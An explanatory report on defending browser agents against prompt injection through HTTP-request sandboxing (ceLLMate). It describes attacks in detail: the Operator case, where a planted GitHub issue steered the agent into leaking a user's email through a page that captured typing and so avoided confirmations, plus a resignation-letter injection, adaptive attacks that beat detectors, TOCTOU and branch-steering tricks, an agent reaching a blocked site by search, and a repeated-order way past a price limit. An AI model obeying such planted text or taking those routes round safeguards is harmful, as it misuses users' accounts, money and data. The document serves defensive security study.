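# HTTP-layer sandboxing for browser agents: limiting what a hijacked agent can do

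## Browser agents, planted instructions and the power of a logged-in session

A browser agent is an AI system that operates websites to carry out a task for a user, such as filling in forms or answering email. It reads pages, clicks, types and moves between addresses, often in accounts where the user is already logged in. This creates a security problem because text on a web page can steer the agent, strangers can write text on many web pages, and the agent acts with the user's own access. HTTP-layer sandboxing is one proposed defense. It checks the network requests leaving the browser and blocks those the user's task does not need, regardless of what the agent has read.

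### The agent loop

*CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng et al., 2025) describes a browser agent as a large language model joined to a runtime, an ordinary program that controls the browser through automation tools such as Playwright or Puppeteer. The runtime captures the state of the current tab, for example as a screenshot and the DOM (the browser's internal tree of the page's elements), and sends it to the model. The model picks the next actions from a fixed set, such as click, scroll and navigate, and supplies the details, such as the address to open or the number of the element to click. The runtime executes the actions, captures the changed page, and repeats the process until the task is complete.

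A browser agent's basic actions, such as clicking, mean very little by themselves. A click may open an email or delete it, depending on what is under the pointer. Other kinds of agent call functions with names like "send email" or "delete email". A security program can refuse such a function by name, but it cannot usefully refuse "click", which could do either.

As of late 2026, stand-alone AI browsers are declining, but the agents inside them are spreading to ordinary browsers. OpenAI shut down its ChatGPT Atlas browser on 9 August, and on 15 October it added many of the same powers to its ChatGPT extension for Google Chrome. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*, the extension's Work mode can control open tabs to send messages, fill out forms and download files, and it can act on sites where the user is already signed in, such as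 Gmail, LinkedIn or Salesforce. The Chrome Web Store lists about 7 million users for the extension. Rijo (2026) notes in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* that Chat mode only reads the tabs, and found it unclear which ChatGPT plans include tab control. Google has a similar function, auto browse, for Gemini in Chrome, and Anthropic offers Claude for Chrome. Perplexity has its Comet browser, though Clubic's *OpenAI ferme ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet est au point mort* (2026) described Comet as slowing in July.

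Browser agents now tend to run in the browser where people are already logged in. Vendors have added safeguards. By default, ChatGPT asks before it works on each new site, as SMARTmania's *ChatGPT nyní umí nahlížet do záložek v prohlížeči* (2026) reports from OpenAI's documentation. InfoCity's *ChatGPT теперь может работать с открытыми вкладками Google Chrome* (2026) adds that it does not submit a form without the user's final confirmation. Hale (2026), in *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks*, reported in September that agents still do not browse well on their own. This is only limited reassurance, since an attacker may need just a few page visits to go right.

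### Why planted text works

Prompt injection is text that an attacker places where a model will read it, written to make the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives an example from the company's own testing. An attacker sends the user an email with hidden instructions, and the user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent comes across the email, takes the instructions for a command, and sends a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead of writing the reply.

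Planted instructions can work because a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's task and the contents of the page as one sequence, and produces its next action from all of it. Developers can label the parts and train the model to give the user's words priority over a web page's. But the labels are just more input, and training makes the model likely to respect them without guaranteeing that it will. Web developers have mostly solved a comparable problem in older software. A web page can contain both text and program code, and if a site prints a visitor's comment carelessly, the browser may run the comment as code. Sites prevent this by "escaping" the comment, which means rewriting the few characters that could start a piece of code. The same fix doesn't work for language models because no particular characters mark the start of an instruction in English. Trail of Bits' *Lack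 of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, the security firm's account of its attacks on several unnamed products, draws the same comparison and calls the failure to distinguish data from instructions a fundamental limitation of language models.

Users often want the agent to follow instructions on a page, such as the steps in a bug report for reproducing the problem or the directions for filling in a registration form. An agent that ignored all such instructions would be of little use for these tasks. The model therefore has to judge which instructions belong to the task, and an attacker can write instructions that look as if they do. It is not clear that better training would remove this difficulty.

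### What a request carries

A browser fetches a page or changes something on a website by sending the web server an HTTP request. Each request has an address, a method that gives the kind of operation (GET asks for something, POST submits something), and headers that carry extra information. Some requests also have a body, which holds the contents of a form or a message. Meng and colleagues give the example of `POST /-/user_settings/ssh_keys`, which adds an SSH key to the user's account on the code-hosting site GitLab. An SSH key is a credential for reaching the user's code.

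HTTP does not link one request to the next, so websites use cookies to do it. After a login, the server typically sends the browser a cookie containing a session identifier, a string that is hard to guess. The browser stores the cookie and sends it back in a header of its later requests to that site, and the server looks up the string to find the account. The vendor TinyFish points out in its newsletter that cookies started as a way to remember a shopping cart and only gradually came to carry the login, and later the user's roles and purchasing authority.

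A valid cookie shows the server that a request came from a browser in which somebody logged in, but not who caused the request. The request looks the same whether the user clicked, the agent clicked for the user, or the agent clicked because it followed instructions in a stranger's text.

Barth (2011), in *HTTP State Management Mechanism*, the internet standard for cookies, described this danger long before language models could browse. A web page can make a visitor's browser send a request to another site, for instance through a form. The browser attaches the other site's cookies, even though the page's author has never seen them. This attack is called cross-site request forgery. Barth attributed it to cookies being "a form of ambient authority", in which the address designates the thing to act on, the cookie supplies the permission, and two different parties can provide the two. Bingler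 (2026), in *Cookies*, the draft of the standard's successor, keeps that passage and adds a partial remedy. A server can mark a cookie "SameSite", and the browser then withholds it from many of the requests that other sites trigger. This helps little against a hijacked agent, because an agent that opens the site itself and clicks around in it produces same-site requests, and the browser attaches the cookie as it would for the user.

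Browsers also keep websites apart with the same-origin policy. An origin is a combination of scheme (such as https), host name and port, and the policy stops a script from one origin from reading another origin's data. For example, a script on a news site cannot read the webmail in the next tab. The policy restricts reading more than sending, so cross-site request forgery was possible despite it. The policy governs scripts inside pages, but a browser agent works from outside them and can copy from one tab and type into another as a person would.

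### The confused deputy

The idea of ambient authority comes from capability security, a school of computer security that objects to permissions a program holds in the background. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines it as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper's example is the Unix operating system, where a program opens a file without presenting credentials, and the system allows or refuses the request based on the account the program runs under. A capability, by contrast, is a reference that both names a resource and grants access to it, so a program cannot use a permission without choosing it.

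*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the classic example of this problem, which involved a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory because it kept a file of usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing information was lost. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler acted for two parties, with authority from each, and had no way to specify which authority to use for which file.

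A browser agent in a logged-in session closely fits Hardy's description of a confused deputy. The cookies give it the user's authority, but some of its instructions come from people without that authority. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) makes this comparison and recommends Hardy's solution, capabilities, for agents on the web. The comparison is imperfect because Hardy's compiler knew its job and only lacked a way to specify on whose behalf it was writing. A hijacked agent has adopted the attacker's goal, and may well use a capability to send email in pursuit of it. Capabilities would reduce the powers available for misuse but would not undo the hijacking.

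Reducing the permissions an agent holds is still valuable. The principle of least privilege holds that every program should have only the permissions its task needs. Miller and colleagues split it into two demands, which are to give access to as few resources as possible and to give it to as few subjects as possible. They observe that, in practice, systems built around access lists grant rights to whole user accounts, so every program a person runs gets all of that person's rights. A login cookie is similarly coarse, so an agent that has to read one message in a mailbox also gets the power to delete the mailbox.

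### The attack on Operator

In early 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this kind of attack on a real product, Operator, a research preview in which ChatGPT used a web browser that ran on OpenAI's servers. In *ChatGPT Operator*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, the user asked Operator to look into an issue on GitHub, a code-hosting site where strangers can post issues on most projects. The issue contained planted instructions. Operator followed them to the settings page of Hacker News, a discussion site where the user was logged in, copied the user's private email address, and typed it into a page that Rehberger controlled.

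OpenAI's safeguards made Operator sometimes tell the user to watch what it was doing, sometimes ask in the chat before it acted, and sometimes stop for a more prominent confirmation when a task crossed from one website to another. Rehberger noticed that Operator tended to ask when it was about to press a button such as "Submit" or "Update", and rarely when it was only typing. His page therefore had no button and sent each bit of text to its server as Operator typed it. The same approach yielded a home address and phone number from Booking.com. He reported the technique to OpenAI, and about three weeks later the scenario seemed to have stopped working, though he did not know what OpenAI had changed.

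No website in this chain had a flaw. Hacker News correctly showed a settings page to a browser with a valid cookie. The safeguards depended on how an action looked on screen, and the leak looked harmless there. Willison (2025), a programmer who has followed prompt injection for years, noted that Operator kept its cookies between sessions by default, so a login from an earlier task could still be active when the attack came.

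Willison calls the underlying pattern the "lethal trifecta". Meng and colleagues summarise it as access to sensitive resources, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside, all in one agent. Operator had all three, and so does nearly any agent in a logged-in browser. The pattern predates 2025. Willison's *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen* described an earlier demonstration by Rehberger in which a web page got ChatGPT's plugins to fetch a user's email and send it off. The trifecta describes theft, but an attacker who wants to delete a user's files needs only planted text and a live session, with no channel to the outside.

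### Where a limit could go

One place to put a defence is the model itself. For Atlas, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a second language model to write injections. This attacker model could test a draft on a simulated copy of the agent and use the agent's reasoning to revise it. OpenAI then trained the real agent against the attacks that worked. The company expects this to reduce the risk, but it wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and it advises users to keep the agent logged out where the task allows. Meng and colleagues write that attackers who adapt to model-based defences appear to break them every time.

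A filter could instead work on the page, removing suspicious text or hiding elements the task does not need before the agent reads them. In the Operator case, it would have had to cut text from the issue the user wanted investigated. A limit on websites would have worked better, since an agent confined to GitHub can open neither Hacker News nor the attacker's page. ChatGPT's Chrome extension has a version of this, with site-by-site approval and lists of allowed and blocked sites, according to Entrevue's *ChatGPT takes control of your Chrome tabs and abandons its own browser* (2026). But Rehberger also once used a GitHub issue to get Operator to change his GitHub status without any confirmation, and a limit on websites would not have prevented that because the agent never had to leave GitHub.

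A check on requests can allow some actions on a site and block others. It can let through the request that loads an issue and block the one that changes a status. ceLLMate, the sandbox that Meng and colleagues built, takes this approach. It does not check why the agent made a request, so a request that the policy permits goes through even if an attacker's text caused it. To check that, a system would have to follow the flow of data and record which text influenced which action, so that a stranger's words could never trigger the sending of a private address. Meng and colleagues leave this tracking out of scope. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, formally connects it to Hardy's confused deputy problem.

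## The case for checking network requests instead of clicks

Nobody would need to inspect an agent's requests if its model reliably ignored planted instructions. Some models came much closer to this during 2026, so the case for a limit outside the model depends on how well they now resist such instructions and how trustworthy the measurements of that are.

### How far training and detection have come

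Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July, resisted prompt injection best in the company's own comparison, which Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes. In a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on it succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within fifteen. Within fifteen attempts, attacks succeeded 5.5% of the time against the previous model, Opus 4.8; 16.5% against Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another developer; and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser-agent test scenarios.

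Earlier Claude models did worse. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in a browser against an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each test environment. The attacker succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% of the time with Anthropic's improved safeguards. Against Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, according to VentureBeat. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These tests differ too much to show a single trend, but the improvement is probably real. Anthropic says Opus 5's largest agent-safety gain over Opus 4.8 was in resisting prompt injection, including in browser use.

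A developer can also put a detector in front of the model, usually a smaller model that reads each page and flags any injection it finds. In *BrowseSafe*, Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) combined such a detector with other layers that treat whatever the agent's tools return as untrusted and clean up the raw page first. They trained and tested the detector on pages with harmless "distractors" that resemble attacks, so that it could not rely on suspicious keywords alone.

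The successor project, *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), used real attacks from pages that a deployed browser agent had read over about a year. Three language models, by vote, identified about 58,000 pages containing instructions aimed at redirecting an agent. The team then trained a small detector on pairs of pages that were identical except for the injection. Given a page's HTML, it classified 98.3% of test pages correctly and raised a false alarm on 1.35% of the harmless ones, at a cost of about 18 cents per thousand pages. GPT-6 Astra, prompted to do the same, raised a false alarm on 14.3% of harmless pages. But if only one page in a thousand carries an injection, even the small detector would produce about thirteen false alarms for each real one.

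Training and detection have a large practical advantage over a sandbox because they work on any website, including the many for which nobody will ever write sandbox rules.

### Attackers who adapt

The main objection is that a low attack success rate on a fixed list is weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who knows the defence and keeps trying. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) built attacks for each of twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Typically, a program wrote an attack, tried it on the defended model, scored the result and used the score to write a better one. More than 500 people also wrote attacks by hand in a competition the team ran. Most of the defences failed over 90% of the time.

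The twelve defenses included every common approach. Spotlighting, which uses markers to help the model tell trusted text from the rest, let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adapted ones. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four detectors failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. One text that got past a detector was written as a company policy requiring staff to log every calendar change by deleting a certain file. It looks like an attack only to a reader who knows that no such policy exists.

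Nasr and colleagues grant that detectors are still useful against unsophisticated attackers. Their own attackers had favourable conditions, including access to a detector's confidence score, and the targets were not finished browser products. Ilia Shumailov co-wrote both this paper and ceLLMate, so the two are not fully independent evidence on whether model-based defences can be enough.

Later work on web agents supports the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues gave an automated attacker up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks. The attacker started with an injection found on a real page and revised it based on the agent's responses. The original injections worked on at most 4% of tasks against any of the seven models tested. After revision, the attacks worked on 30.7% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.2% against GPT-5.5, and between 79% and 95% against the other five. In the Gray Swan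 benchmark, attacks had succeeded within fifteen attempts only 5.9% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 20.8% against GPT-5.5. The two tests used different tasks and allowed different numbers of attempts, but the difference shows how much a success rate depends on the attacker.

Chen and colleagues also found that models can recognise an attack and still follow it. In about three quarters of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that page as an attack when asked separately.

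Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, report that adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time, averaged over ten defences for agents that see only screenshots and eleven for agents that also get a list of the page's elements. This average shows little about the effect of adaptation, because the agents ran on a small open model against which attacks succeeded about 90% of the time with no defence, and most of the defences barely helped even against fixed attacks. SnapGuard, a screenshot detector, is more informative because it did work against fixed attacks. Adapting the attacks raised their success rate against it from 15.9% to 80.6% for the agent with the element list.

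The same team retrained another detector on its attack pages. The retrained detector stopped the fixed attacks completely, but it also flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups for one type of agent and 77% for the other. In *WebTrap*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) found a similar tradeoff. Filtering suspicious passages out of what the agent read cut attacks sharply, but the agent also completed fewer of its users' tasks.

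It is uncertain how much of this applies to the newest models. Chen and colleagues did not run their adaptive attacks against Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is impressive, but the sample is small. If the true success rate were 1% and the scenarios were independent, a test of that size would still show no successes more than a quarter of the time. An attacker also doesn't need a high success rate, because a comment on a popular page may reach many agents. At a rate of 0.2%, a million visits by agents would produce about 2,000 hijackings.

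A check outside the model may have wrong rules or block something the user wanted, but it doesn't take instructions from the page, so an attacker cannot get around it by finding better wording. Meng and colleagues designed ceLLMate to work even when the attacker has complete control of the agent, and they present it as an addition to trained models and detectors. Some evidence suggests that limits of this kind hold up better. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks on Progent, which restricts the functions an agent may call, succeeded roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of the time. However, Progent's own developers ran those tests, and they did not test a browser agent.

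### The semantic gap

An agent's clicks, keystrokes and scrolls are a poor basis for an outside check. Meng and colleagues consider a user who wants an agent to check out on Amazon only if the total is under $50. The agent might place the order by clicking at the point (246, 1023), but a rule about clicks there would be meaningless because the same point holds something different on the next page, on a larger screen or after a little scrolling.

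This mismatch between the terms people use for a rule and the terms a program uses to enforce it is called the semantic gap, a phrase older than language-model agents. Meng and colleagues cite *Virtuoso* (Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues, 2011), which concerns virtual machines, simulated computers that run as programs on real ones. A security monitor outside a virtual machine is hard for malicious software inside it to disable. But the monitor reads the machine's memory as raw bytes and must infer from them which programs are running and which files are open. Meng and colleagues also cite a 2010 paper by Sommer and Paxson on machine learning for intrusion detection, where a related gap exists because a program can flag network traffic as unusual, but the person on duty needs to know whether it is an attack.

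A monitor outside a virtual machine is protected from tampering but has less information about what is happening inside. A guard that checks a language model's clicks from outside has the same problem. A designer wants a checkpoint beyond the attacker's control where events still have recognisable meanings. Older systems have such checkpoints. A program on an ordinary computer must go through the operating system to open a file, so a rule can refer to files, and an Android app must use a similar interface to reach the phone's services.

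Click-level checks can use more than screen coordinates. Many agents choose from a numbered list of page elements, so a guard could look up the chosen element and refuse a button labelled "Delete". A guard could also ask a second model whether the proposed action fits the user's task. DeAction, one of the defences that Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tested, does this. It reduced attacks somewhat, but with the small model they used, it also raised alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs for the agent that had the element list and in 5 of 60 for the agent that had only screenshots. Both kinds of guard also depend on what the page displays, which the attacker may partly control.

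### A blocked site and a search engine

Meng and colleagues reused the attack on Operator against an agent built with browser-use, an open-source framework. They added a simple rule that blocked the agent from navigating directly to Hacker News. The agent still reached the site by searching for it on DuckDuckGo and clicking the result.

Even one such case shows that banning an action does not necessarily prevent its outcome. The agent had several ways to reach the page, and the rule blocked only one of them. The agent may not have been trying to evade the rule, since a person whose bookmark failed would probably use a search engine too. Listing every sequence of clicks that leads to a forbidden page is impractical on all but the smallest sites.

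Meng and colleagues call their experiments preliminary and give no number of runs, so the trial doesn't show how often agents find a way around such a rule or whether some models do it more than others. The rule was also weak. A browser that refused to load anything from Hacker News, however the agent got there, would have stopped this agent without any analysis of what each request does. The trial is therefore a good argument for checking what the browser loads instead of what the agent asks for, but not for the finer distinctions that ceLLMate draws between requests to the same site.

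### Two attacks on click-level checks

Two known attacks can defeat even a guard that understands the page it is looking at.

The first attack, usually called TOCTOU ("time of check to time of use"), exploits the delay between a check and the action it approves. A guard examines the page, correctly judges that the button under the pointer is harmless and approves the click. Before the click lands, a script on the page swaps the button for another one. Agents are good targets because a model may take several seconds to choose an action after it receives a screenshot. Meng and colleagues cite a 2025 advisory in a Google security repository about such an attack, which could make Operator click on a site it had not meant to.

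In branch steering, which needs no such timing, the attacker alters elements of the interface so that a valid action has an unintended effect. Suppose an agent follows a plan, fixed before it sees any web page, that lets it click "Continue" whenever a dialog box appears. An attacker who can draw a dialog box on the page can make "Continue" do something else, and the click still follows the plan. Meng and colleagues point to a system by Foerster and colleagues (2026) that has an agent verify what is on the screen before each step of a plan, but Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that branch steering still works against it.

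The pop-ups that Zhang, Zhong and colleagues used rely on a similar trick. One displays "Welcome back", a sign-in prompt, and a "Continue" button that links to a malicious program. The screenshot doesn't show where the button leads. When it led straight to a download, the undefended agent with the element list fetched the file in all 180 runs. But the true address was in the page's code, and it appears in the request as soon as the agent clicks.

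If a ceLLMate policy forbids deleting a project, the agent cannot delete it by clicking a button labeled as something else. Meng and colleagues go further and claim that ceLLMate blocks all attacks that manipulate the interface, because it never relies on the interface to interpret an action. This is too strong. ceLLMate reads some values from the page, such as the total of an Amazon order. A disguised button also still works if the policy permits the request behind it, so an attacker could steer a shopping agent into adding the wrong product to the cart.

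### The argument for the HTTP layer

The argument that Meng and colleagues make for checking requests can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent changes something in a user's account only when an HTTP request reaches the website's server.
2. Each such request has a stable meaning, as with the POST that adds an SSH key on GitLab.
3. A program in the browser can intercept every request from the agent's session and stop it.
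4. Therefore, one checkpoint covers every route through the interface.

The first premise holds because websites store data such as email on a server. When someone deletes an email in a webmail page, the message may disappear from the screen at once, but it stays in the mailbox until a request reaches the server.

A request and the server's own records are plausibly enough to identify an operation, because the server has no access to the screen and must carry out the operation from these alone. Adding an SSH key produces the same request whether the agent clicks the button or presses Enter, and wherever the button is on the page. But other people may not be able to tell what a request does, so ceLLMate needs somebody who knows the site to write down which requests correspond to which actions, and to update the list when the site's developers change them.

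The first two premises have exceptions, such as sites that send changes over WebSockets (long-lived connections whose messages are often in a site's own format). The third is an engineering requirement, which ceLLMate meets only if no other browser extension interferes with its requests.

Where the premises hold, the checkpoint covers the cases that are hard for click-level rules to cover. The agent that went through DuckDuckGo still had to request a page from Hacker News. The text the attacker stole through Operator also left the browser in requests. The malicious "Continue" button produces a request to an unfamiliar address, which a default-deny policy blocks because it refuses anything no rule explicitly allows.

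Checking requests only helps against attacks that have side effects, though. An attacker may want the agent to give the user a false answer, for instance that a bad product has excellent reviews, and the agent can do this without sending a forbidden request. Chen and colleagues measured such attacks separately and found that they succeeded more often. Against Sonnet 5, adapted attacks on the agent's answer worked 40.6% of the time, and attacks that had to change something worked 7.9% of the time. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 81.4% and 28.5%. Training and detection are therefore still needed against false answers. Request checks would help most with the five weaker models, on which between 59% and 91% of the attempts to change something succeeded.

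### Why rules for named tools do not carry over

Researchers had already built systems that work outside the model to limit agents that act by calling named functions. Progent is one such system, and CaMeL and Fides also control how data flows between the functions. None of these systems transfers easily to a browser agent.

A rule for an email assistant can allow `send_email` only for people in the user's contacts, because the function takes the recipient as an input. A browser agent sends the same email by calling `click` with the number of a page element, and that number is meaningful only for the page's current state. To apply the same rule, a guard would have to identify which clicks send an email and find the recipient on the page.

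Websites could remove the problem by offering agents named functions. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an emerging standard for connecting AI systems to outside services, allows this. Amazon, for example, could publish one function for searching and another for buying, and a sandbox could then control access to each. Meng and colleagues accept that this would work but doubt that it will happen soon, noting that TLS, the encryption behind the "https" in web addresses, took about two decades to reach most websites.

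ceLLMate instead gives names to the requests that websites already accept, so that a rule can refer to `PlaceOrder` even though the agent only clicks. This also takes work for every site, which makes the contrast with MCP less sharp than Meng and colleagues suggest. The difference is that an outsider, such as a company's security team, can write the list of names without waiting for the website to change anything.

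## How an HTTP-layer sandbox works, step by step

ceLLMate is a Chrome extension. For each website, it needs a list of the requests that matter and a set of rules about them. Before the agent starts a task, a language model picks the rules that fit the task and the user approves them. While the agent works, the extension compares each request with the approved rules and cancels the ones they do not allow. The code is open source. Meng and colleagues cite the work on its project page as a preprint, so it may not have gone through peer review.

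Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a coffee maker on Amazon for at most $50. An attacker has planted instructions in a product review for the agent to buy a 56-inch television and ship it to the attacker. Meng and colleagues discuss a nearly identical case.

### Who and what the design trusts

In ceLLMate's threat model, the attacker can write parts of other people's websites, such as a product review, an ad, or the title and description of a GitHub issue. The attacker cannot take over all of Amazon or GitHub, but can run their own websites, like the page that collected the stolen email address in the attack on Operator. The attacker may use any injection technique.

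The design trusts the browser, the people who write a site's list and rules, and the user's prompt. Meng and colleagues require the prompt to name the website and set out the steps of the task, and the user must not have pasted it from an untrusted source. "Follow the command on this webpage" doesn't qualify because nobody can tell from it what the agent will need to do. These requirements rule out some useful tasks. A user who wants the agent to work through a stranger's bug report would have to read the report first and spell out the steps.

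The agent also has to stay inside web pages, where it can click, type and navigate. It must not be able to change browser settings, open local files or use the browser's developer tools. With access to settings, it might switch the extension off, and with developer tools, it might edit a price on the page before the extension reads it. Administrators can enforce these limits through Chrome's management policies. The current version handles one task at a time, with no follow-up requests from the user, and assumes that the agent finishes each action before starting another.

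If the user approves a malicious website for a task, ceLLMate lets the agent use it. Meng and colleagues equate this mistake with installing a malicious app and leave it out of scope.

### Registration: giving requests names

In the first phase, somebody who knows the website writes its agent sitemap. The name comes from the sitemaps that websites publish to help search engines find their pages. An agent sitemap instead lists the actions on a site that matter for security, along with the request that carries out each one. Part of the sitemap that Meng and colleagues wrote for Amazon looks like this:

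| Action | Method | Address pattern on www.amazon.com |
|---|---|---|
| `ViewCart` | GET | `/gp/cart/view.html*` |
| `UpdateCart` | POST | `/cart*` |
| `PlaceOrder` | POST | `/checkout/p/*/spc/place-order*` |

An asterisk stands for any text, so the last pattern matches an order whatever identifier Amazon puts in the middle of the address. An entry can also specify what the request's body must contain. The entry for `PlaceOrder` leaves that field empty because the method and address are enough to recognise an order.

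Each entry also has a plain-language description and, if the rules need them, a list of arguments. An argument is a fact about the action that a rule may depend on, with instructions for finding it. `PlaceOrder` has one argument, a number called `totalAmount`.

The order request contains the item identifiers but not the price, so the extension has to get the total from the checkout page. The sitemap entry gives that page's address pattern and a selector, an expression that picks out one element of the DOM. This selector picks the fourth line of the order summary, so it could easily break. If Amazon added a discount line above the total, the fourth line might hold some other amount, and the rule would compare the wrong number with the limit without anyone noticing.

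Some requests contain all the information needed to apply a rule. When a GitLab user creates a personal access token, a string that lets a program act for the user, the request body includes the token's name, expiry date and scopes, which are the powers the token will have. A rule can therefore limit the scopes by checking only the request.

The site's developers also write policies, and these refer only to the names of actions. A policy has a name, a list of actions, a description and an effect, which is "allow", "deny" or "condition". `view_shopping_cart` allows `ViewCart`, and `update_shopping_cart` allows `UpdateCart`. The policy for purchases is conditional. In simplified form, it contains:

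```
policy       purchase_amount_leq
action       PlaceOrder
effect       condition
parameter    maxAmount      (fixed before the task starts)
argument     totalAmount    (found when the agent orders)
test         totalAmount <= maxAmount
```

The "leq" in the name stands for "less than or equal". In ceLLMate, a small JavaScript function makes this comparison and also checks that both values are numbers. Other conditional policies can use any value the sitemap has instructions for finding. For Airbnb, Meng and colleagues describe a policy that lets the agent book only if the dates and location match the user's request.

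The sitemap is separate from the policies, so if Amazon moves its checkout to a new address, its developers change one sitemap entry and every policy that mentions `PlaceOrder` still works. The separation also lets a company's security team write its own policies with Amazon's action names, without studying Amazon's requests.

For any two of a site's policies, either one must cover every action the other covers, or they must have no actions in common. This lets software choose the least permissive policy that covers an action. For example, all the policies that cover `ViewCart` share that action, so they must be nested from smallest to largest, and the software can choose the smallest. Without this requirement, a site might offer one policy for viewing and updating the cart and another for viewing the cart and ordering. Neither would be the smaller choice for a task that only involves viewing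 the cart, because each allows an action the other doesn't.

This requirement is stronger than a partial order, which is what Meng and colleagues call it, because any collection of sets is partially ordered by inclusion, including the two overlapping policies in that example. It is also incomplete, because it compares policies only by their actions. A policy that allows placing orders up to a limit and one that allows placing any order cover the same action, so the requirement doesn't determine which is less permissive, even though the first clearly is.

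### Instantiation: choosing the rules for one task

The user types "Buy a coffee maker on Amazon for at most $50". ceLLMate uses a language model to identify which websites the task needs, and the model should return amazon.com. If the user types only "buy a coffee maker", the model should find no website, and ceLLMate then rejects the task without giving the agent any permissions.

ceLLMate next fetches Amazon's policies, which the design has Amazon publish at a fixed address on its site. It gives the model the task and the policies' descriptions and asks for the smallest set that is enough. For the coffee maker, the agent needs to put something in the cart, look at the cart and order, so a good answer is `update_shopping_cart`, `view_shopping_cart` and `purchase_amount_leq`. In the same step, the model fills in the parameter from the prompt, setting `maxAmount` to 50.

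The planted review cannot affect this choice because the model making it sees no web pages. The model can still make mistakes, although the models that Meng and colleagues tested chose correctly for most tasks. The user then sees a box with the selected policies, their descriptions and the $50 limit, and can change any of them before approving.

The result is a composite policy, which stays in force until the agent finishes. It contains the three policies, the limit, and an allowlist of other servers that Amazon's pages need. Web pages usually depend on several servers, so the sandbox would break them without an allowlist. For example, Amazon's pictures come from a separate domain, GitLab sends usage data to an analytics service, and some shops let customers pay through Apple Pay.

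The example allowlist for Amazon also includes an advertising domain. The threat model includes ads among the places where attackers may write, so the allowlist could let an injection reach the agent. This is consistent with the design, which doesn't try to keep injections out, but it means that content from an allowlisted server isn't necessarily safe to read.

### Enforcement: checking each request

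The extension combines the selected policies with the sitemap to build a lookup table. Each row pairs a kind of request with a decision, so the extension doesn't have to work through the policies again every time the browser sends something. The check adds a modest delay. For the coffee maker, the decisions come out as follows:

| Request | Decision |
|---|---|
| Load the cart page | Allow |
| Change the cart | Allow |
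| Place an order | Run the price test with a limit of 50 |
| Carry out another action in Amazon's sitemap, such as changing the delivery address | Block |
| Send Amazon a request that its sitemap does not list | Allow |
| Load something from a server on the allowlist | Allow |
| Contact any other website | Block |

The fifth row is an exception to default deny. It spares the developers from listing every harmless request, but a dangerous action they forget to list also gets through.

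Most of these decisions need only the table. The price test takes more work because the part of the extension that intercepts requests, called the background script, cannot read web pages. The extension therefore also puts a content script, a small program that can read the DOM, into each page. An order goes through these steps:

1. The agent opens the checkout page. The background script recognises the address from the sitemap and sends the content script the selector for the total.
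2. The content script reports the total at once, and again whenever it changes. The background script saves the latest value.
3. The agent clicks the order button, and the browser prepares the POST request.
4. The background script finds the request in the table and runs the test on the saved total and the user's limit.
5. If the result is true, the browser sends the request. If it is false, the extension cancels it.

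If the agent tries to buy a $60 coffee maker, the test compares 60 with 50 and returns false, so Amazon never receives the order. A $49 coffee maker passes. If the hijacked agent tries to buy the television, the order fails the price test if the television costs more than $50. The extension separately blocks the change of delivery address.

The background script saves the total in advance because, as Meng and colleagues found, the browser has already discarded the checkout page when the order request goes out. The script also usually can't ask the page for the total while handling a request. According to Google's *chrome.webRequest*, the reference for the interface through which extensions inspect requests, Chrome holds a request until the extension's function returns an answer. For almost all events, the function has to answer directly, so it can't send the page a message and wait for the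 reply.

According to Google's documentation, if the extension's function fails with an error, Chrome ignores it for that request and lets the request through. A bug in a policy's test could therefore let through an order that the policy should block. To prevent this, the extension has to catch its own errors and cancel the request when one occurs. The check that both values are numbers helps, because a missing total can then fail the test instead of crashing it.

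### A second order for $49

An attacker who knows the limit can write a review that tells the agent to place two separate orders for a $49 coffee maker. The test compares only each order's total with the limit, so both orders pass and the user pays $98.

Meng and colleagues point out this weakness themselves. The permission that the user really meant to give was to place one order of up to $50, and no test of a single request can express "one". The extension needs to remember what the agent has already done. With a counter *n* that starts at zero, the rule for `PlaceOrder` becomes:

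allow if `totalAmount` ≤ 50 and *n* < 1, then set *n* to 1.

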